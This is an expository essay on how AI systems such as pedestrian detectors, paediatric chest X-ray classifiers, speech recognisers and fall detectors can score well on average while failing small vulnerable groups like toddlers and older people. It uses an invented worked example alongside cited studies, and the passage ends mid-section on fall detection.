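# AI failure thresholds that fall inside small, vulnerable groups: estimating, finding and weighing the harm

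## How a good average can hide a dangerous threshold

A failure threshold is a point along a measurable human trait, such as height, age or clarity of speech, at which an AI system starts to fail much more often. Developers usually judge a system by its average performance, which a small group barely affects. So if the threshold falls inside a small group whose members are easily hurt, the system can score very well even though a few people suffer most of the harm it causes. The problem arises with pedestrian detectors, medical image readers, speech recognisers and chatbots. Researchers have studied parts of it under names including hidden stratification (unrecognised subsets inside one category of data) and disaggregated evaluation (testing a system separately for different groups of people).

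### An invented detector

Suppose a system that detects people in front of a vehicle has 1,000,000 encounters a year, and in 2% of them (20,000) the person is a toddler. The toddlers' heights are normally distributed with a mean of 88 cm and a standard deviation of 8 cm, so about two thirds of them are between 80 and 96 cm tall. The system fails to detect the person in 0.1% of encounters with people taller than some height *t*, and in 20% of encounters with people shorter than *t*. Everyone who is not a toddler is taller than *t*.

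The system is invented, but the heights are close to real ones. *Recumbent length in centimeters for persons 3 months-3 years*, a table from a US survey of 1988 to 1994, gives one-year-old boys a mean length of 82.2 cm. *Height-for-age BOYS*, a World Health Organization growth table, gives boys of three and a half an average height of 99.9 cm, with a standard deviation of only about 4 cm. The spread in the example is wider because it mixes children of different ages.

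Now put *t* at 88 cm, the toddlers' mean height, so that half of them fall below it.

| | Encounters a year | Failure rate | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers below 88 cm | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Toddlers above 88 cm | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 0.1% | 980 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 2,990 |

The system succeeds in 99.7% of encounters. Toddlers account for 2% of the encounters and 67% of the failures.

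An *attribute* is a measurable property of a person or case along which performance changes, such as height in this example, voice pitch, or the amount of training text in a language. The *failure curve* gives the probability that the system fails at each value of the attribute. Here the probability is 20% below *t* and 0.1% above it. The *failure threshold* is the value, or narrow range of values, at which the curve rises steeply, in this case as height decreases. *Exposure* is the number of times members of a group encounter the system in a given period, which for the toddlers is 20,000 a year. *Severity* is the size of the harm from a failure, on a stated scale such as days in hospital. Exposure times the probability of failure gives the expected number of failures, and multiplying that by severity gives the expected harm.

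The failure threshold is easily confused with the *operating cut-off*, the score above which a system acts. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how face recognition software computes a similarity score for two photographs and counts them as the same person if the score is above a number the operator has chosen. Nearly all such systems use one fixed number for everybody. A developer can change this cut-off in a minute, but the failure threshold is a fact about whom the system fails, expressed in units such as centimetres or years, and has to be discovered.

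The two are still connected. Grother and colleagues point out that a difference in scores between groups has no consequence until it moves people across the cut-off. If shorter people tend to get lower detection scores, a single cut-off for everyone produces a height below which the detector often misses people. Lowering the cut-off would lower that height but cause more false alarms.

### Why the average barely moves

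An overall failure rate is the average of each group's failure rate, weighted by the group's share of encounters. If a group makes up a share *p* of encounters, and the system fails its members at rate *f* and everyone else at rate *g*, the overall rate is *pf* + (1 − *p*)*g*. For the toddlers that is 0.02 × 10.05% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or 0.299%. If the system failed toddlers no more often than everyone else, the overall rate would be 0.1%, so the hundredfold gap adds only about 0.2 percentage points. Even a system that failed every toddler would succeed in 97.9% of encounters.

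*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example, in which a system is tested on 90 people from one group and 10 from another. It is right about all of the 90 and wrong about all of the 10, so its accuracy is 90%. Real systems can have similar, though smaller, gaps. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites software that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin. *CIFA* (2026) reported face-analysis models with overall accuracies between 92% and 99% whose accuracy on the worst subgroup was as low as 66%.

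Whoever assembles the test sets the weights by choosing how much of it each group makes up. Burnell and colleagues observe that the face classifier's accuracy would rise sharply if testers used only light-skinned faces, although the system would be no better. Likewise, the detector scores 99.9% on a test with no toddlers and 94.9% on a test that is half toddlers. Each figure is correct, but only for the mix of people in that test.

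People also misjudge changes in percentages near 100. Grother and colleagues call this the "high nineties" effect. A fall from 98.5% to 97% looks slight, though it means twice as many failures, so they report error rates instead. In the toddler example, the fall from 99.9% to 99.7% looks even smaller, but failures nearly triple, from 1,000 to 2,990 a year. How one states the gap between groups matters too. Barocas and colleagues note that one can describe failure rates of 1% and 10% as a difference of nine percentage points or as a tenfold risk.

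A better average can leave some people worse off. Suppose an update to the detector halves the failures among everyone who is not a toddler and raises *t* from 88 to 90 cm. Total failures fall from 2,990 to about 2,890, but failures with toddlers rise by almost 400.

There is evidence that trades of this kind happen. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from one set of hospitals and tested them on images from another source. Across the whole new set, models that were more accurate on the original hospitals' images were also more accurate on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for images on which this relation reverses and found 55,000, about three quarters of the new set, on which the correlation was −0.60. Because they were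 looking for reversals, the three-quarters figure doesn't indicate what an ordinary subgroup would show. But the result does rule out the assumption that picking the model with the best average is safe for every large part of the population.

The obvious remedy is to break results down by group, and *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends printing the worst group's performance beside the average. However, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the standard industry leaderboards for language models rarely publish such figures.

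### What makes a group vulnerable

So far we have treated failures the same, no matter whom they affect. A *vulnerable group* is a group of people who are harmed more by the same failure, or who are less able to notice, avoid, correct or report it.

Toddlers meet every criterion. The same impact injures a toddler more than an adult. A toddler may also not recognize the danger when a vehicle is not slowing down, whereas an adult who notices can step aside. Afterwards, a toddler cannot describe what happened or complain to the company as an adult can. A developer who relies on complaints to learn about failures will therefore hear mostly about the 980 and little about the 2,010.

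An error does far less harm when it can be corrected. Grother and colleagues class a face-recognition gate's rejection of its rightful user as an inconvenience because the user can usually try again. A person in front of a moving vehicle can't try again if the system makes an error.

Severity can also vary within a single category, and a model may do worst on the most severe cases. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 on those who had none. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were in danger, than on those already treated.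 The treated patients made up 80% of the pneumothorax cases and raised the average. The patients without drains are a *slice*, a subset of test cases that share a describable feature and on which the system does worse than average. The researchers suspect the pattern is common in medicine, since serious disease tends to be rarer than mild disease.

If a failure with a toddler does three times the damage of a failure with anyone else, the toddlers' share of the total harm in the example rises from 67% to 86%. The factor of three estimates only damage. Someone may also think that harm to a small child should count for more than equal harm to an adult. A number that expresses this judgement is a *harm weight*. It belongs in a separate column from the severity estimate, because the ethical judgement can't be settled by the evidence about injuries used to correct that estimate.

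### Outside the group, beyond it, or through it

How much trouble a threshold causes, and how easily anyone finds it, depends on where it lies relative to the group. The table moves *t* and holds everything else in the example fixed, including the 0.1% failure rate for everyone who is not a toddler. (At 116 cm that is generous, since a real threshold there would catch many older children as well.)

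| Threshold *t* | Position | Failures with toddlers a year | Success with toddlers | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | Below almost every toddler | 21 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 88 cm | Through the middle of the group | 2,010 | 90.0% | 99.7% |
| 116 cm | Above almost every toddler | 3,999 | 80.0% | 99.5% |

With the threshold at 60 cm, almost nobody falls below it. At 116 cm there are more failures than at either of the other two thresholds, but the overall score is still 99.5%. Testing toddlers separately will reveal the problem immediately, because the failure rate is the same for nearly every toddler and the group's average therefore describes its members accurately.

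With *t* at 88 cm, the average failure rate for toddlers is 10%, but the rate for any individual toddler in the example is either 0.1% or 20%. Splitting results by group is the standard remedy for a misleading average, but here the group's own average is misleading too. As Barocas and colleagues put it, "No group is a monolith". A lower threshold can be even harder to spot. With *t* at 80 cm, the system succeeds with 96.7% of toddlers, which a reviewer might well accept, but it still fails with one in five of those shorter than 80 cm.

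The test result then depends on which toddlers took part. Suppose the testers recruit boys of three and a half, who follow instructions better than one-year-olds. Based on the WHO table, only about one in 700 of them is shorter than 88 cm. The test would find almost nothing, and the report could truthfully state that the system had passed a test with young children. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits of clinical risk models, lists three possible explanations for the same clean result: there is no gap, the auditors looked at the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small for the test to show anything.

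Small errors also matter more when the threshold falls inside the group. People cluster around the middle of a bell curve, so shifting the threshold by one centimetre at 88 cm moves about 1,000 toddler encounters across it and changes the yearly count by about 200 failures. The same shift at 60 cm changes the count by less than one. An error of a centimetre could come from a handful of test results, a camera mounted slightly higher than in the trials, or a town whose toddlers are a few months younger than average. Engineers would normally guard against such errors with a *safety margin*, a gap between the estimated threshold and the conditions in which they allow use. When the threshold falls inside the group, any such margin excludes some toddlers whom the system serves well.

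### Slopes and labels

The sudden jump at *t* keeps the arithmetic simple, but real failure curves may well slope. If the failure rate instead falls in a straight line from 20% at 80 cm to 0.1% at 96 cm, the system still fails toddlers 2,010 times a year, because the extra failures above 88 cm balance the reduction below it. But the risk for a 90 cm child rises from 0.1% to 7.6%. A tester who knows only the group's total cannot tell whether the failure rate drops suddenly or gradually, and if it drops gradually, there is no single height at which the danger stops.

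The way people name groups also doesn't match the way systems fail. Laws, product manuals and test plans refer to children or the elderly, but the detector in the example responds to height. The label "toddler" covers 10,000 encounters a year in which nothing goes wrong, and on a real street it would leave out an adult crouching to tie a shoelace, whom the detector could also miss. Grother and colleagues mention a camera whose field of view is so narrow that it crops the heads of tall people, and the software then rejects them. A tester who sorted those rejections by sex would probably find that men fared worse, and might look for the fault in the face-recognition model instead of the lens.

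Barocas and colleagues compare grouping people by social categories, such as race and gender, with grouping them by observable properties, such as skin tone or hairstyle. Social categories shape people's lives and line up with disadvantage, which is a good reason to test by them, but they are contested and hard to assign. Observable properties avoid some of those difficulties, but testing by them reveals little about the social groups themselves. Either way, a single factor may be too coarse. For example, the face classifiers that did badly on darker-skinned women did better on women as a whole and on darker-skinned people as a whole.

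*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audits models that forecast the course of Alzheimer's disease and give each forecast a range that should contain the true value a set share of the time. Over all patients, the ranges met that target. For the patients at highest risk, they fell short in 57 of the 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target rate that the audit covered. The average shortfall was 6.1 percentage points when the subgroups were drawn by clinical risk, and zero when they were drawn by sex, age, education or race. Individual demographic groups may still have fallen short, since the zero is an average, but an auditor who split these patients only by the usual demographic labels could easily have cleared the models.

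## Why performance drops for young children: pedestrian detection, chest X-rays and speech recognition

Young children are smaller than adults, their organs have different proportions, and their voices are higher. A system trained and tuned mostly on adults therefore gets less signal from a child, or unfamiliar signal. The signal changes gradually with age, so a three-year-old looks and sounds much like a child of two and a half. But the system's behaviour can change abruptly, because it has to turn a score into a decision.

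### From a weaker signal to a missed child

Pedestrian detectors perform worse on young children partly because children appear smaller in the camera image. A person's height in pixels is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. If a 175 cm adult is 50 pixels tall at 35 metres, an 88 cm toddler is 50 pixels tall only at 17.6 metres. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers the difference in about 1.25 seconds, so a detector that needs 50 pixels finds the toddler that much later than the adult.

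The detector tends to compute a lower score when a person takes up fewer pixels. Suppose the invented detector reports a pedestrian when the score is above a cut-off of 0.50. Its average score is 0.60 for people 100 cm tall and falls by 0.01 for every centimetre below that. Clothing, posture and light make individual scores vary around the average for each height in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05.

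| Height | Average score | Missed at a cut-off of 0.50 | Missed at a cut-off of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 0.60 | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 95 cm | 0.55 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 90 cm | 0.50 | 50% | 2% |
| 85 cm | 0.45 | 84% | 16% |
| 80 cm | 0.40 | 98% | 50% |

Over these 20 centimetres the average score falls by a third, while the share of people missed rises from 2% to 98%. The failure threshold is centred on 90 cm, where the average score equals the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off by 0.10 moves the threshold down to 80 cm. The steepness of the failure curve depends on the scatter. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the same rise would take 60 cm, and a tester would see a gentle slope.

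Developers usually choose the cut-off that best balances misses and false alarms on a set of validation cases. If nearly all of those cases come from adults, the cut-off suits adults, and nobody has checked how well it works for children, whose scores are lower.

The effect of the cut-off varies between detectors. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight pedestrian detectors on street images containing 194,909 people and counted the misses at several cut-offs. YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector from 2025, missed 19.8% of people at a cut-off of 0.25, 31.3% at 0.5 and 62.0% at 0.75. The miss rate of Cascade R-CNN, an older design, rose only from 5.6% to 10.8% over the same range, because it gave most of the people it found a high score. A miss rate doesn't count false alarms, so a low cut-off always looks good on this measure, even though it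 could make a vehicle brake for shadows.

*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of chest X-rays, isolates the cut-off's effect more cleanly. The researchers trained a model to recognise a range of findings, some of them rare, and then chose the cut-offs in two ways without changing the model or its scores. The ordinary way maximises F1, a measure that balances the share of alerts that are correct against the share of cases found. The alternative, which they applied only to rare findings, picks the cut-off that finds the most cases in whichever group of patients the model serves worst, provided that at least 5% of the alerts are correct.

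On 1,500 test images, the switch cut the miss rate for rare findings from 47.1% to 26.9% but raised alerts for them from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 images. Requiring 10% of alerts to be correct gave a compromise, with 31.3% of rare findings missed and 18.2 alerts per 100 images.

The patients who went from missed to found had the same scores both times, so their scores alone can't explain the earlier misses. But changing the cut-off doesn't help a patient who scores lower than most healthy people. When Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison on 78,946 images from a US collection, where the model ranked rare cases much less well, the miss rate fell only from 86.6% to 74.1%. The study is not about children, and its smaller test set contains just 3 to 19 cases of each rare finding, so the first pair of miss rates is imprecise. It is still good evidence that misses depend on the cut-off as well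 as on how well a model ranks patients, because the scores did not change.

### Pedestrian detectors and children

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest comparison of children and adults. The researchers tested eight published pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images filmed from vehicles in Europe and the United States. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, which produced 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of the adults and 43.89% of the children. The children's miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher, or 85% higher in relative terms, though the researchers describe it as 20.14% higher.

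Children were 3% of the people in these images, so the overall miss rate, about 24.3%, is barely half a point above the rate for adults.

The detectors included in the average also differ widely from one another. The last two columns below are calculated from the miss rates and the numbers of adults and children.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio | Children's share of all misses |
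|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 | 4% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 | 9% |
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 | 13% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 1.8 | 5% |

Faster RCNN missed fewer children than any other detector, but its ratio is among the worst because it did even better with adults. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to which detector to buy, but developers can use it to see who the remaining failures affect. As detectors improve, children may well account for a growing share of those failures.

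An earlier study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), compared 33 methods on 589 people in urban photographs, about 7% of them children. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. The size of that gap is uncertain because the study included only about 40 children, all from one collection. In the larger test by Li and colleagues, 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset showed a statistically significant gap, so it is unlikely that a single unusual dataset or detector explains the difference.

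The eight detectors missed 18.80% of adults by day and 37.72% at night. For children, the miss rate rose from 41.25% to 63.20%. The last figure is rough because the dataset filmed entirely at night contains only 68 children, but it suggests that poor light and small size together make pedestrians harder to detect than either does alone.

Li and colleagues found that the boxes drawn around children and around undetected pedestrians both tended to be small, and no child's box was more than 400 pixels high. This is consistent with the explanation that detectors miss children because they take up fewer pixels, but it doesn't prove it. A proper test would compare children with adults who appear equally tall in the image. Brandão lists other possible causes. Children's postures vary more because they run, play and bend down to pick things up, and children are rare in training photographs partly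 because they are at school when people take them.

The test also left out the people who are hardest to detect. Li and colleagues included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, because annotators can't judge the age of smaller or more hidden figures. Toddlers shrink below 50 pixels at about half the distance at which adults do, so the rule removes toddlers at distances where it keeps adults. Those are the toddlers a detector is most likely to miss, so the true gap at a given distance could easily be wider than 20 points.

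Obstacles probably widen the gap between children and adults further. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a lower-body joint, such as a knee or ankle, raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 points for an upper-body joint. A parked car is a typical obstacle, and one that hides an adult's legs can hide most of a toddler.

### What the tests say about vehicles on the road

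The detectors in the comparison of children and adults are now old. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested three versions of YOLOv12, a 2025 design, but they did not separate children from adults and excluded people under 60 pixels, so their results cannot show whether newer detectors have closed the gap. YOLOv12 still missed many people at common cut-offs, and whom it missed depended on posture and viewing angle. It did worse on people seen from the side, as they usually are when crossing in front of a car, than on people facing away.

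None of these tests involved a complete vehicle. Many self-driving cars carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. A child who takes up few pixels in a camera image may still reflect enough laser pulses to register as an obstacle, even if the software can't identify it. Brandão warns that the data used to train lidar systems could also include too few children.

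A vehicle also sees the same pedestrian many times as it approaches. If detection in each of five successive images were independent, a child with a 43.89% chance of being missed in each would be missed in all five only 1.6% of the time, and an adult 0.08% of the time. The ratio between the two risks would grow from 1.8 for a single image to about 22 for all five. Real images are far from independent, because whatever hides a child in one, such as darkness or a crouching posture, usually persists into the next. The 1.6% is therefore too low, and the ratio could be anywhere between 1.8 and about 22.

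Miss rates on single images are best treated as evidence that one component is weak. They cannot be converted into accident rates, and evidence about fleets such as Cruise's and Waymo's has to come from the companies' own tests and incident records.

### Hearts that look too large

In chest X-rays, a young child's body can push the score in the opposite direction. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest. A healthy heart takes up less than half the width in adults but can take up to 60% in newborns, according to *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022). A healthy baby's heart can therefore look like a diseased adult one. Commercial software in the study flagged an enlarged heart in a three-month-old boy whose heart was normal for his age. In a four-month-old girl, it flagged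 a normal thymus, a gland that is large in infants, as lung disease, with a score of 88 out of 100. Such false alarms can lead to needless tests for healthy children.

Hua, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, measured how this error changes with age. They trained classifiers to detect enlarged hearts on four collections of mostly adult X-rays and set each classifier's cut-off on similar patients. Then they ran the classifiers on healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a hospital in Vietnam. Younger children had a higher rate of false alarms (correlation with age −0.928), and this pattern held for all four training collections. Among healthy adults, the rate showed no consistent trend with age.

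The children's images came from one hospital and the adults' mostly from others, so a gap between the two groups could reflect different equipment. Equipment is a weaker explanation for the trend among the children, whose images all came from the same hospital. Hua and colleagues also adjusted the contrast of the children's images to match the adults', and the false alarms remained.

The study reports the result for children "under 11 years old", but 11 is where the children's data end, not a threshold. The strong correlation also reveals little about the shape of the curve, since false alarms could rise evenly as age decreases or jump in infancy and still give a figure near −0.9. Because all the children were healthy, the study could not measure missed disease.

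Hua and colleagues blame a shortage of data. They reviewed 181 public collections of medical images. In the collections that gave enough information about age, children made up just under 1% of patients (about 4,600 of 489,000), compared with 22% of the US population. There were about 47 adult images for each image of a child among X-rays, and 302 among CT scans. The shortage is worse than the X-ray ratio suggests, because 70% of the children's X-rays come from a single collection for estimating bone age, which is of little use for hearts and lungs.

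### The youngest do worst

The published results for the commercial software allow a rough estimate of the age at which its performance drops. Shin and colleagues ran it on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients up to 18 years old. Leaving enlarged hearts aside, it was wrong about 238 X-rays, 81.5% of them from children aged two or younger. That age group had about 760 X-rays in total, so the software was wrong about roughly a quarter of them, compared with 3% of the rest. Two-year-olds accounted for 15.1% of the errors and three-year-olds for only 2.5%. Unless the hospital saw far fewer three-year-olds than two-year-olds, the failure rate falls steeply around the third birthday.

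This result comes from one hospital and one product, and the radiologist who supplied the correct answers had seen the software's output, which may have made the software look better than it was. Similar results from other tasks make the age pattern more believable. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied adult-trained systems to children's images without adapting the systems. All but two found worse performance, and performance was worst for children aged two and under.

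One of the reviewed systems traces the outline of the lungs, and the researchers scored it by how much its outline overlapped with an expert's. The overlap was 95.4% for adults, 93.8% for patients aged 11 to 18, 83.2% for ages 2 to 11, and 36.8% for children under two. Someone who tested only schoolchildren would have seen a mild decline and, by extrapolating from it, might have badly underestimated the drop for children under two.

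In the same study, the overlap for the under-twos rose from 36.8% to 86% after the developers adapted the system to the shape of children's lungs. Another group in the review trained software to outline organs in CT scans, using scans of both adults and children. Its overlap with the experts' outlines was between 0.79 and 0.97 for every organ and age group, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A version trained only on adults had scored between 0.07 and 0.65 for the youngest. In these tasks, the images of small children contained the information the software needed, but its developers had not trained it on enough of them.

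Other tasks are harder in children because the target is smaller. In one of the reviewed studies, lung nodules averaged 5.4 mm across in children and 11.0 mm in adults. One nodule detector found 95.5% of nodules in adults but only 53.1% in children. A second found fewer in adults (83.9%) but more in children (68.4%). A hospital that chose between them by adult performance would have picked the one that missed more nodules in children.

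### Would a separate cut-off for children help?

If an adult cut-off is part of the problem, the simplest remedy would be a different cut-off for children. The maker of the commercial chest software recommends a cut-off of 15 on its 0-to-100 score. Two groups have tried other cut-offs for children, one higher and one lower.

A 2024 study by Shin's group, which Laborie and colleagues summarise, set a separate cut-off for each finding. Most were below 15, including 11 for a collapsed lung and 6 for fluid around the lungs. Across all children, the software ranked patients very well, with an AUC between 0.973 and 0.996. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) But in the youngest children it missed half of the collapsed lungs at the adult cut-off and still missed 40% at the lower one. In 2022 the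 group had reported that the software found 98.5% of 67 collapsed lungs across all ages, so the figures for the youngest probably rest on very few cases.

Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, tested the software on 958 children aged 2 to 14. One of the researchers works for its maker. At the adult cut-off of 15, most of the software's errors were false alarms, which affected 26% of the healthy children aged 2 to 6 and about 10% of those aged 7 to 14. The best single cut-off for all the children was 44.5. It reduced false alarms from 134 to about 58 but increased the number of ill children the software missed from 25 to 40.

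"Best" here means that the cut-off maximised the sum of the percentage of ill children found and the percentage of healthy children cleared. This gives a percentage point of each equal weight, whatever the disease. Someone who thinks missing a collapsed lung does far more harm than a needless second look would choose a lower cut-off. The researchers also chose 44.5 using the same children on whom they report its results, so it would probably perform a little worse on new ones.

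The two studies differ in the children's ages, the findings and the method of choosing a cut-off, so they don't contradict each other. But they make a single correct cut-off for children seem unlikely. A cut-off that spares healthy four-year-olds from false alarms could make the software miss more illness in infants.

Changing the cut-off can only partly restore performance when the model also ranks cases less accurately. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, adapted eight image models to adult chest X-rays and tested them on adults and children. Every model ranked the children's images less accurately, with AUC falling by more than 10 points out of 100. RAD-DINO, one of the strongest, fell from 92.3 to 79.2. Its F1 at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 fell much further, from 56.5 to 24.0, as expected if the children's scores had also shifted relative to the cut-off. Such a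 shift would be only part of the explanation, because F1 also falls when a disease is rarer in the test images. The adults' and children's images also came from different collections, so the effect of age can't be separated from that of the dataset.

The models also differed widely in ways that the adult results did not predict. With the lightest form of adaptation, BioViL-T scored 80.7 on adults and 39.2 on children, worse than guessing, while BiomedCLIP scored 85.4 and 75.0. Retraining each entire model on adult images raised BioViL-T's score on children to 68.2 but lowered BiomedCLIP's to 71.8.

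### Adult systems that worked on children

Models trained on adults sometimes work well on children. In *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis*, Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues (2026) trained a model on microscope images of gut tissue from 8,421 adults, 961 of whom had coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. They tested it on 708 children from two other hospitals. The AUC was 99.1% for adults and 98.8% for children, so the model ranked children by likelihood of disease almost as well as it ranked adults.

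Using a single cut-off still led the model to miss some ill children. At the standard value of 0.5, it found 89.3% of the adult cases and 80.2% of the children's, missing 17 of 86 ill children. All 17 had predicted probabilities between 10% and 50%, within the 10% to 65% range that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as uncertain. If a pathologist reviews the cases in that range, about 15% of the total, the model misses none of the ill children in the remainder. With only 86 ill children, however, a low miss rate could have gone unnoticed.

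There was no sign of a drop among the youngest children. The model found 9 of the 10 cases in those aged one to five, but ten cases are too few to settle the matter. The small fall in performance may have nothing to do with age, because the children's hospitals and one of the scanners were new to the model. Three of the researchers own shares in Lyzeum, the company where the lead author works.

A plausible reason for the success is that the model's input doesn't show the child's size or shape. The model examines small patches of tissue at a fixed magnification, and damaged gut lining looks much the same in a five-year-old as in a fifty-year-old. The successes in the review by Laborie and colleagues involve similarly local or stable targets. Software for judging thyroid nodules on ultrasound had an AUC of 0.913 to 0.929 in children, compared with 0.922 to 0.938 in adults, and a program that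 outlines organs in the head and neck did equally well with both. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a developer could sensibly start by checking whether the attribute that changes with age is present in the model's input.

### Children's speech

Speech recognisers compare many possible words and output the one with the best score, usually without applying an operating cut-off to individual words. As a child's voice differs more from the voices in the training data, the correct word's score falls until a wrong word scores higher, and the output changes abruptly.

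The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and invented words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser invents enough words. For adults reading aloud in good conditions, current systems are below 2%. Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025), in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, tested four recognisers on about 1,000 American schoolchildren reading from a script. The table gives the results for two of them, Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and a small version of OpenAI's Whisper.

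| School grade | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten (about age 5) | 84.6% | 66.8% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 42.4% |
| 2 | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 23.8% |
| 6 | 30.3% | 64.6% |
| 8 | 22.0% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 55.6% |

Whisper's error rate falls by more than half between kindergarten and first grade. With the youngest children, it adds 47 invented words for every 100 the child spoke, and these make up more than half of its errors. The models tested were small or older, and the largest current ones probably do better, but the steep change among the youngest children matches the pattern in medical images.

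The jump in grade 6 needs another explanation, since a twelve-year-old's voice is closer to an adult's than a ten-year-old's is. From that grade on, none of the recognisers left out any words, which suggests that the older pupils read much shorter items, perhaps single words. A recogniser uses neighbouring words to guess an unclear one, so short items are harder. Singh and colleagues found that age and the number of words in a recording had the largest effects on errors, ahead of background noise and pronunciation. A tester who plotted errors against age alone could have mistaken a change in the reading material for a second failure threshold at twelve.

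Age affects several aspects of speech, including pitch, pronunciation and vocabulary. The researchers separated their effects statistically, using a diagram of causes they had assumed beforehand. Experiments that change one factor at a time, for example by shifting the pitch of a recording, give stronger evidence.

Training on children's speech reduces errors, at least on similar speech. After Singh and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 further on recordings of children talking with a tutoring program, its error rate on new recordings from the same collection fell from 25.2% to 15.6%. Whisper improved less, from 21.6% to 19.7%. The paper's figures conflict for the scripted readings, which come from a different collection. Its overall results show wav2vec 2.0 improving from 54.0% to 32.4%, but its breakdown by grade shows the model getting worse in every grade. In the same breakdown, Whisper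 improves in kindergarten, from 84.6% to 62.8%, and gets worse in every other grade. It is therefore unclear whether the gains carry over to a new setting, and a developer would have to test each age again after retraining.

Figures of this kind mostly begin at about age five. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (Li, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) reviews speech technology for children under three and finds that researchers working with this age group attempt simpler tasks, such as identifying who is speaking or whether a sound is babbling or crying. Part of the failure can happen before recognition starts, because programs that clean up recordings have mostly learned from adult speech. According to the review, they will probably treat most of an infant's sounds as noise and remove them. Human listeners also struggle with young children's sounds, and volunteers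 who sorted toddlers' sounds into five types, such as crying and laughing, matched the experts' labels only 67% of the time.

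## Drops for older people, minority-language speakers and people in crisis

Testers can estimate a toddler's height from a photograph, so they can sort a detector's misses by height. With other vulnerable groups, the attribute that matters is harder to observe. Two 80-year-olds may fall in very different ways, or pause for very different lengths of time between words. When someone is in danger, a chatbot has little evidence of it beyond that person's messages.

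### Soft falls

Some older people wear a sensor that measures acceleration and calls for help when the readings look like a fall. Developers have very few real falls to train these detectors on. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) estimated that recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of monitoring. Most developers have therefore used simulated falls by healthy volunteers, often onto mats.

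Bagalà and colleagues ran 13 published fall-detection algorithms on 29 real falls and found that they detected 57% on average. The one with the best balance of misses and false alarms detected 83%, although it had detected 100% of the simulated falls in its developers' test. Most of the real falls came from patients with a rare brain disease that resembles Parkinson's, so the exact figures may not hold for other older people.

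The attribute is the force of the impact, measured in multiples of gravity (g). The algorithm that found 83% of falls ignores any impact below 2.8 g, so its failure curve has a vertical step at that value. Unusually, the operating cut-off and the failure threshold are the same number, because the score is the attribute itself. The falls it missed were mainly forward falls and falls onto a bed or sofa or against a wall.

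Another algorithm originally had a cut-off of 3.52 g, but the weakest of the 29 real falls peaked at 1.79 g. Bagalà and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 1.79 g. The algorithm was then certain to catch all 29 falls, but it raised between 22 and 85 false alarms a day for each of three patients.

A soft fall can still do great harm if the person can't get up. According to research that Bagalà and colleagues cite, up to 47% of people who fall without injury can't get up unaided, and half of the older people who lie on the floor for hours after a fall die within six months. Some of them were probably already very ill, so the time on the floor can't account for every death. But a detector that responds only to hard impacts will miss some of the people who most need help.

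Recent methods have the same weakness. In *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026) trained six methods on falls simulated by 14 volunteers and tested them on 150 real falls from a collection whose participants averaged 76 years old. They also trained the same methods on real falls and tested them on people who were not in the training data.

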